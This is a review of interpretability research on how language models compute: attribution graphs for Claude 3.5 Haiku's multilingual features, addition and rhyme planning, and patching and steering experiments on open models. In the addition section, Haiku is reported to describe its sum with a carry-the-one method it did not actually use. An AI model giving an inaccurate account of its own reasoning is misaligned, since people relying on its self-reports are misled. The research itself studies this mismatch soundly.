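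The researchers could change each part of the task separately. When they replaced the features for antonyms with features for synonyms, Haiku gave a synonym of "small". When they replaced the features for size with features for heat, it gave the opposite of "hot". Both answers were in the language of the original prompt, although the replacement features came from an English one. Replacing the features that track the language changed the language of the answer but not its meaning. The synonym features had to be activated at about four times their normal level before the swap took effect.

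English still has a special role in Haiku. The shared features for largeness often have stronger direct links to "large" or "big" than to the equivalent words in other languages.

The researchers also found overlapping features when they compared whole paragraphs with their translations, with the most overlap in the middle layers. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the proportion of features shared between languages is more than twice as high in Haiku as in a smaller model.

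In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) found that this sharing doesn't depend on post-training or on English. They trained models similar to GPT-2 on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, with English making up 20% to 90% of the text. They scored each feature from 0 (active in only one language) to 1 (equally active in all five). Scores were highest in the middle layers whatever the share of English. The same pattern appeared in a model trained without any English, but not in smaller models with only four layers.

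### Adding 36 and 59

Haiku adds 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate with an exact last digit. Features for "about 36" and "about 60" lead to one for "the sum is near 92". A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 leads to one for "the sum ends in 5". The estimate and the last digit together give 95.

The feature for 6 and 9 works like an entry in a memorised addition table. Ameisen and colleagues explain why the network needs an intermediate step of this kind. Suppose that a feature gets an input u from the first number and v from the second, and is active when they add up to more than zero. Then

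[u(1) + v(4)] + [u(2) + v(3)] = [u(1) + v(3)] + [u(2) + v(4)]

If the feature is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, both brackets on the left are positive. At least one bracket on the right must then be positive, so the feature is also active for 1 + 3, which is 4, or 2 + 4, which is 6. A feature for "the sum is 5" therefore can't be computed directly from the two numbers. The network first needs features for narrower combinations, such as particular pairs of digits.

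When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, Haiku answered 98 with high confidence, as if it were adding 9 and 9 to get the last digit. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, though the same logic would predict 92. The researchers warn against drawing strong conclusions from the exact digits.

Haiku's answer depends on both memorisation and computation. It has memorised that 6 and 9 make a number ending in 5, but it doesn't need to have seen 36 + 59 before. GPT-3 may have added three-digit numbers in a similar way. If a model gets the last digit right but its estimate of the sum is slightly off, its answer can be wrong by exactly ten. For example, it might answer 615 for 358 + 267, which looks like a forgotten carry even if the model never carries.

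The same table feature is active in some texts that contain no written sum. In one list of references, Haiku had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume came out in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with one for 9 and 9, Haiku's prediction changed to 1998. If Haiku had simply memorised the citation, changing an addition feature should not have changed the last digit.

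Haiku can also use a sum as a step in a longer calculation. When it completes "(4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27, the features for 4 + 5 promote the answer 9 but also feed into the multiplication. Other features, which respond to the type of expression, help Haiku give the final result instead of the intermediate one.

When the researchers asked Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it wrongly said that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The graph for its answer, 95, in that conversation had the same kinds of features as before. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Haiku learned to explain sums by imitating human explanations, but learned to do them through a separate process. For the same reason, a model's statements about whether it plans ahead are weak evidence.

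### What the method misses

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their examples from these successes and call them a biased sample. The examples show that Haiku sometimes works in these ways, but not how often.

The transcoder is also an imperfect copy. Its reconstruction error for Haiku was 21.7%. When Ameisen and colleagues ran their best transcoder in place of the feed-forward networks of a smaller, 18-layer model, the modified model's top choice for the next token matched the original's only half the time, on a test that excluded the easiest tokens. On a request for malware with scrambled spelling, Haiku's graph for the scrambled words consisted almost entirely of error nodes, which nobody can interpret, so the graph didn't show why the model refused. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*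 (2026), a review, notes that removing error nodes from a related kind of graph severely disrupts the model.

The graphs also take Haiku's attention weights as given, so they show what information moved between positions but not why. When Haiku chose option B, 1945, as the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer back to that option but didn't show how Haiku had recognised it as correct. One crucial step in the antonym example also seems to work by changing where Haiku attends, which the graph doesn't explain. According to Anthropic, even a graph for a short prompt takes a person a few hours to understand.

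A transcoder could reproduce Haiku's activity perfectly but compute it in a different way. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, separate transcoders for each layer show a chain of seven steps, all involving Copenhagen features, while the cross-layer transcoder collapses the chain into features at the first layer. Their interventions are only a coarse check on such differences, because they usually change whole groups of features and use the layer where the effect is largest.

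Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and colleagues at several organisations report in *The Circuits Research Landscape* (2025) that other groups have reproduced many of the findings on small open models. They also describe a problem with the addition example. Other studies suggest that transformers represent numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometry. A transcoder can break such a shape into many separate features, so Haiku's addition table may be partly a product of the method. Each graph also covers only one sum, so it doesn't directly show a general procedure for addition.

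*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) argues that many transcoder features just replicate single neurons, and builds graphs directly from the neurons of Gemma 3 27B. Ameisen and colleagues had found that neurons gave clearly worse results than transcoders in their tests. If neurons work as well, researchers may not need a substitute network to trace a model's steps.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, compare the transcoder to a model organism in biology, such as a mouse that stands in for a person. Findings from such a stand-in carry over only if it resembles the original in the right ways. But Šekrst and Geld accept that the Dallas test avoids part of this problem, since Haiku itself answered "Sacramento". The California features still came from the transcoder, so the test doesn't show how closely they match Haiku's own way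 of representing a state. The test is still strong evidence that Haiku's answer depends on an intermediate step.

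## Intervening on planned words in rhymes and short answers

If the first line of a rhyming couplet ends in "fright", the second should end in a word like "night" or "light", and a writer knows this several words before reaching the rhyme. A model could write any sensible line and look for a rhyme only at the last word, or it could choose "night" first and write a line that leads up to it. Both methods can produce the same couplet, so to tell them apart, researchers change a hidden state before the model writes the second line and see which words change.

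### Steering and activation patching

Suppose a couplet begins "She felt a sudden sense of fright". To patch the model's hidden state, researchers first run the model on the same line with "fear" in place of "fright" and save the hidden state at one layer and one position, such as the last word or the line break. They then run the model on the original line, replace the state at that layer and position with the saved one, and let the model write the second line. The saved state can affect later positions through attention, while the rest of the prompt stays the same. If the second line now ends in "appear", the saved state carried information about the new rhyme and the model used it.

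Nicole Ma and Nick Rui used this method in *Where's the Plan?* As controls, they also tried a state from an unrelated sentence about the weather and a state of all zeros. The state from "fear" produced the new rhyme up to 96% of the time in Gemma-3-27B and 90% in Qwen3-32B, while the controls almost never did, so the disturbance alone doesn't explain the change.

Steering adds a direction to a hidden state. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, calculated their directions from averages. To turn rhymes with "sick" into rhymes with "pain", for example, the change is

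new state = old state + 1.5 × (average "pain" state − average "sick" state)

Each average covers 85 first lines, so most of what is specific to any one line cancels out. A factor of 1 would move a state at the "sick" average exactly to the "pain" average. Maar and colleagues used 1.5 because overshooting worked more consistently. They added the direction at only one token and one layer.

Researchers can also strengthen or suppress individual transcoder features, as Lindsey and colleagues did when they replaced Texas features with California features in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used the same method on the model's poems.

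### The carrot and the rabbit

Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for a couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Haiku wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit" as the second line. The researchers had expected it to improvise, but when they traced "rabbit" back through the model, they found features for both "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line. Features for the sound of "it" had activated these word features.

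When researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Haiku wrote lines such as "His hunger was a powerful habit". They also suppressed both candidates, "rabbit" and "habit", while strengthening a "green" feature taken from another poem, and repeated this at each token in turn. The last word changed only when they intervened at the line break.

The words before the rhyme changed too. In the original line, the "rabbit" features had helped produce "like" by activating features for comparisons. The "habit" line has no comparison. Because "like a starving" suits "rabbit" but not "habit", this change is the best evidence that Haiku was planning backward from the rhyme.

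In a random sample of 25 poems, strengthening a "rabbit" or "green" feature made Haiku end the line with that word 70% of the time. After a line about the silver moon's gentle light, for example, it normally wrote "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" strengthened, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", where the mention of a meadow leads up to the last word. A line from a poem about a chatbot, "who tried to be helpful and green", is less convincing because the earlier words could have led to almost any adjective. The 70% figure counts only last words, and Lindsey and colleagues didn't measure how often the rest of the line fitted.

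"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports features for planned words in only about half of the poems examined. Either the transcoder missed such features in the other poems, or Claude 3.5 Haiku doesn't always plan.

### Where open models keep the rhyme

Haiku's weights are not public, so other researchers have tested open models. Maar and colleagues steered 23 base and instruction-tuned models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Steering at the last word of the first line worked in all of them. In most, the new rhyme appeared about as often as the correct rhyme did without steering.

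This is weaker evidence of planning than it may seem. Steering the word "wing" towards rhymes with "light" is much like replacing "wing" with "light" in the prompt. A model that did not plan, and looked back at the first line only when it needed a rhyme, would also write a different rhyme.

The line break is a better place to test because it has no sound of its own. Steering at the line break had a clear effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. Maar and colleagues also found a feature in Gemma2 9B that responds to words rhyming with "night". In a couplet with that rhyme, the feature is active at the line break after the first line but not after the second, when there is no rhyme left to prepare. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B isn't active at the line break, and steering there doesn't work in that model either.

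Ma and Rui studied 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families with probes and patching. When predicting ordinary text eight tokens ahead, the probes did no better than guesses based on word frequency. In couplets, the second rhyme comes about eight tokens after the line break on average, but probes at the line break predicted it far better than they predicted ordinary text at that distance.

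In the largest model of each family, the rhyme was also clearly easier to read at the line break than at the first token of the second line. But only one of the 14 models made much use of the information at the line break. The table shows how often the models produced the new rhyme when Ma and Rui patched the states at one position in every layer.

| Model | Patched at the last word | Patched at the line break |
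|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

When they patched one layer at a time in Gemma-3-27B, the effect at the line break peaked at 63% in layer 33. The effect at the last word dropped sharply around layer 30, so the model seems to copy the rhyme from the last word to the line break and then read it from there. Most of the copying takes place in five attention heads, the units that carry out attention within a layer. Changing only what those heads copied produced the new rhyme 57% of the time.

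These figures come from just five pairs of first lines, and the 95% confidence interval for the 63% peak is 48% to 78%. Even so, the difference from the other models is large. Llama-3.1-70B has more than twice as many parameters as Gemma-3-27B, so size alone doesn't determine whether a model uses the line break.

In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) looked for Haiku's method in four open base models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. He first stopped each poem just before the rhyme and strengthened a feature for a different word. In all 247 cases with a clear effect, the intervention worked best at the final token of the prompt. Intervening there can make a model write the word without any planning, because the rhyme is the next word.

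He then steered at the line break and let the models write the whole line. In 703 of 720 samples from one version of this test, the new word became the first word of the line, and the rhyme stayed the same. Finally, he replaced the complete state at the line break, at every layer, with one from a poem that had a different rhyme. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when he changed nothing. Jacopin thinks his findings limit how far the Haiku result generalises but don't refute it, because his models were much smaller and he found his features differently. The state replacement didn't depend on features, though, and its result agrees with what Ma and Rui found in small models.

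### "A" or "an"

The choice between "a" and "an" is a simpler test of backward planning because it depends on the sound of a word the model hasn't written yet. Hanna and Ameisen gave five Qwen-3 models 458 descriptions of jobs and objects, such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The two smallest models always chose "a". The 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" for more than 80% of the descriptions that needed it, and among the models in between, the bigger ones did better.

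In the largest model, features for "accountant" were active before the model wrote the article "an", and they strengthened features that promote "an". When Hanna and Ameisen removed such features, the models became less likely to write "an" where it was correct. When the models had wrongly chosen "a", making the features five times as strong greatly raised the probability of "an". Strengthening random features didn't help. The interventions made little difference when "a" was correct, probably because "a" is much more common in English and a model can use it by default.

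An "accountant" feature might promote the token "an" directly. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen changed the noun features while holding all other features fixed. The effect was much smaller than when the other features could change too, so much of it must pass through them, for example through features that promote "an".

The model might treat "an accountant" as a single long word, so that choosing "an" is just starting that word. Hanna and Ameisen reply that the models also choose correctly between "is" and "are" in sentences such as "there is 1 dog left", where that explanation is much less plausible. Smaller models sometimes wrote "there are 1 dog". They had computed the number but hadn't used it to choose the verb.

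The base versions of Qwen-3 with at least 1.7 billion parameters chose "an" correctly slightly more often than the instruction-tuned versions. The base versions did worse on "is", perhaps because those questions involve arithmetic, which instruction tuning emphasises. Models therefore don't need post-training to plan in this way.

Maar and colleagues found signs of planning in much smaller models. They steered the models at the end of questions such as "What large mammal is endangered?", which can reasonably be answered with "an elephant" or "a whale". Steering towards "whale" made that answer more common and shifted the article from "an" to "a". This held across all 23 models. It doesn't contradict the result for Qwen-3, because a model can lean towards the right article without choosing it reliably.

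Steering might also work by changing the article first, which then leads the model to a different noun. A small test on Gemma3 27B makes this less likely. The question was "There were 7 keys but 4 were lost. How many keys are left?", and the answer had to continue from "Now there". When the researchers steered towards the answer 1, the model wrote "is" in 93% of samples and "1" in 58%. When they put "is" in the prompt without steering, it never wrote "1", so the new verb can't explain the new number. But this example worked unusually well. Across the ten test questions with an answer of 3, steering changed the number only 9% of the time.

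A model might also have memorised which article goes with each noun. Kim and Lee (2026), in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, tested this in three instruction-tuned models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. They first found a direction in the models' token embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent tokens at the input) that separates words starting with a vowel sound from the rest. They fitted this direction only to words whose spelling matches their sound, such as "apple" and "banana", but in Llama 3.2 3B it also correctly classified all 41 exceptions, including "hour" and "university".

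Kim and Lee then invented tokens that differed only along this direction and placed them in Chinese sentences for the models to translate. Moving a token towards the vowel end shifted the models from "a" to "an". These tokens weren't in the training data, so the models can't have memorised an article for them. But the token was in the prompt, so the models didn't have to predict the noun. Kim and Lee also used a method based on Future Lens to examine the position where the article is due. They found that the models predict the noun there and use its sound to choose the article.

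### Planning in code

In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Jatin Nainani and colleagues looked for planning in Gemma-2-2B. They counted a feature as part of a plan only if subtracting it removed the later token it promotes and also changed the next token and at least one token in between. They excluded cases where the later token was already in the prompt or the changed text was nonsense.

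The instruction-tuned version completed the carrot couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No feature met all the conditions. The features for "habit" affected the output only just before that word, so the model seems to have improvised the rhyme, whereas Haiku had considered it in advance.

The researchers also tested the model on 60 short Python exercises that it could solve. They found planning in 13 and improvisation in 11, and couldn't assign the rest to either group. One exercise asks for the largest number that can be made from a list of digits, for example 421 from 1, 4 and 2. The model's solution begins by sorting the list, with "digits.sort()". A feature that promotes "sort" was active before the model wrote "digits". When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model began with "max_num" instead, never sorted the digits and got the answer wrong.

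This fits the idea that the model wrote "digits" in order to sort them. But the different first word might also explain the rest, because a program that begins with "max_num" is likely to continue differently even if the model chooses each token without planning ahead. A useful control would be to suppress the feature, force the model to write "digits" anyway and see whether "sort" still follows. Nainani and colleagues note that some features that met their conditions promoted one relevant token along with several unrelated ones, so it is less certain that those features represent a plan.

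The base version of Gemma-2-2B solved all 11 exercises in the improvisation group and 7 of the 13 in the planning group. It had planning features too, but they sometimes competed or pointed to the wrong token. In an exercise that required the formula n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6, some features promoted the "2" it needed and others promoted a minus sign, and the model got the formula wrong. Suppressing the minus-sign features corrected it. Nainani and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning refines planning but doesn't create it. The sample is small, but the conclusion fits the results for "a" and "an".

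### Do the words in between lead up to the rhyme?

The case for planning in couplets depends on the words before the rhyme, because an intervention can change the rhyme even in a model that improvises. If a model plans backward from the rhyme, changing the rhyme should also change the words that lead up to it.

Maar and colleagues tested this by removing the first line. For example, after "The house was built with sturdy, reddish brick", Gemma2 9B wrote "And stood for years, enduring every trick". They kept only the second line, deleted "trick" and had the model generate the last word again. "Brick" was no longer in the input, so only the rest of the second line could lead the model to an "-ick" word. In every model, the original rhyme came back more often than chance. Lines written under steering led to the new rhyme about as reliably as unsteered lines led to the original one.

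Part of this effect might come from subject matter. Lines ending in "night" or "light" are often about darkness or the sky, so the averages behind a steering direction could differ in subject as well as sound. Steering could then make the whole line about light, which would make "light" a likely last word even if the model hadn't chosen it in advance.

Hanna and Ameisen used a different test and found little backward planning in Qwen-3. They suppressed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and strengthened those from another couplet. With this steering, the 14-billion-parameter model produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with about 60% correct rhymes without it. They took this as forward planning. The words before the new rhyme also changed, and in the two largest models, the steered lines diverged from the originals earlier than randomly sampled lines did.

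However, the new words didn't make the models more likely to produce the new rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen steered the models towards the new rhyme as the models completed both the original lines and the steered ones, and the rhyme appeared about equally often after each. If the steered lines had been leading up to the new rhyme, it should have appeared more often after them.

The table compares how the studies tested the words in between.

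| Model | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | tracing one word and comparing example lines | the words often suit the new ending |
| 23 open models | completing the second line without the first | the rhyme returns more often than chance |
| Qwen-3 | completing old and new lines under steering | the new rhyme is about equally common after both |
| Gemma-2-2B | suppressing features for "habit" at earlier tokens | no earlier words change |

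The results for the 23 open models and for Qwen-3 may both be right. Without the first line, only the words in between can bring back the rhyme, so even a slight influence is visible. In the Qwen-3 test, both the first line and the steering still affected the last word, which could hide a slight influence. But the new rhyme appeared less than half the time, so a strong influence could still have shown. The method for finding rhyme features also missed some of them, so Hanna and Ameisen may have changed only part of a plan. Most likely, the rhyme affects a few words in these models' lines but doesn't determine the whole line.

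Studies of how the models produce the rhyme support this. In Qwen-3, features that detect that a line is about to end cause the model to attend to the first line and retrieve the rhyme. In Gemma2 9B, Maar and colleagues found two attention heads that attend to the first line throughout the second, but usually affect the choice of words only near the end of the second line. Changing the output of these heads reproduced 59% to 93% of the effect of steering in four examples. In one of them, steering changed "enduring every trick" to "enduring sun and rain" and left the earlier part of the line unchanged.

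Hanna and Ameisen also found features in Qwen-3 that prepare short phrases. When the model was about to end a line with "in the night", a "night" feature was sometimes active before the model finished the phrase. They strengthened such features while the models continued simple children's stories. In one story, the model had originally written that a girl saw a cat. With the feature strengthened, it wrote that she saw "a cat in the night". In the largest model, only about 10% of the outputs contained the new word, led up to it with a phrase and stayed coherent.

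### What counts as planning

Maar and colleagues call planning universal because they found signs of it in every model they tested. Their result is compatible with that of Nainani and colleagues, who say planning isn't universal because they found that one model plans on some tasks and improvises on others.

It is harder to say whether planning requires a model to represent a particular word. Maar and colleagues tried to steer models between "night" and "light", which rhyme. This changed the probability of either word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma2 9B and 50 in Gemma3 27B, a weaker effect than steering between rhymes. These models seem to represent the sound that the line must end on more strongly than any one word. Hanna and Ameisen's definition of planning allows a planned concept as well as a planned word, so a sound could qualify, but Nainani's requires a specific token. Haiku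 meets this stricter requirement on the carrot couplet, because it had features for "rabbit" and "habit", and suppressing one led it to use the other.

When the rhyme is chosen also matters. A poet who remembers the rhyme two words before the end and then writes "in the night" has planned, but only a short phrase. Hanna and Ameisen would call this local planning, while people who think planning means choosing an ending before starting the line would call it improvisation.

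A successful probe alone doesn't show planning under any of these definitions. *Before the Choice* (2026) notes that the probe may have learned to reconstruct the information itself. Hanna and Ameisen repeated Dong and colleagues' experiment with animal stories, and their probes could often predict which animal Llama 3 8B would introduce next. They then replaced the states at the end of the prompt, at every layer, with those from a prompt that had led to another animal. In all the models they tested, the story changed to that animal less than 10% of the time. The models might also have stored the choice at other positions, so this doesn't rule out planning. But the wording before each animal did little to prepare for it. For example, "a small, curious" could lead to many animals besides the fox that followed.

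All these experiments cover short distances. The article comes one token before its noun, and the rhyme comes about eight tokens after the line break. Even the sentence task in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (2026) covers only a couple of dozen words. In that task, a model has to write a sentence of a given length that ends in a given word, such as a 10-word sentence ending in "telescope". The model almost always got the length exactly right below 11 words, and its errors grew slowly after that. The prompt also supplies the last word, so the model doesn't have to choose an ending.
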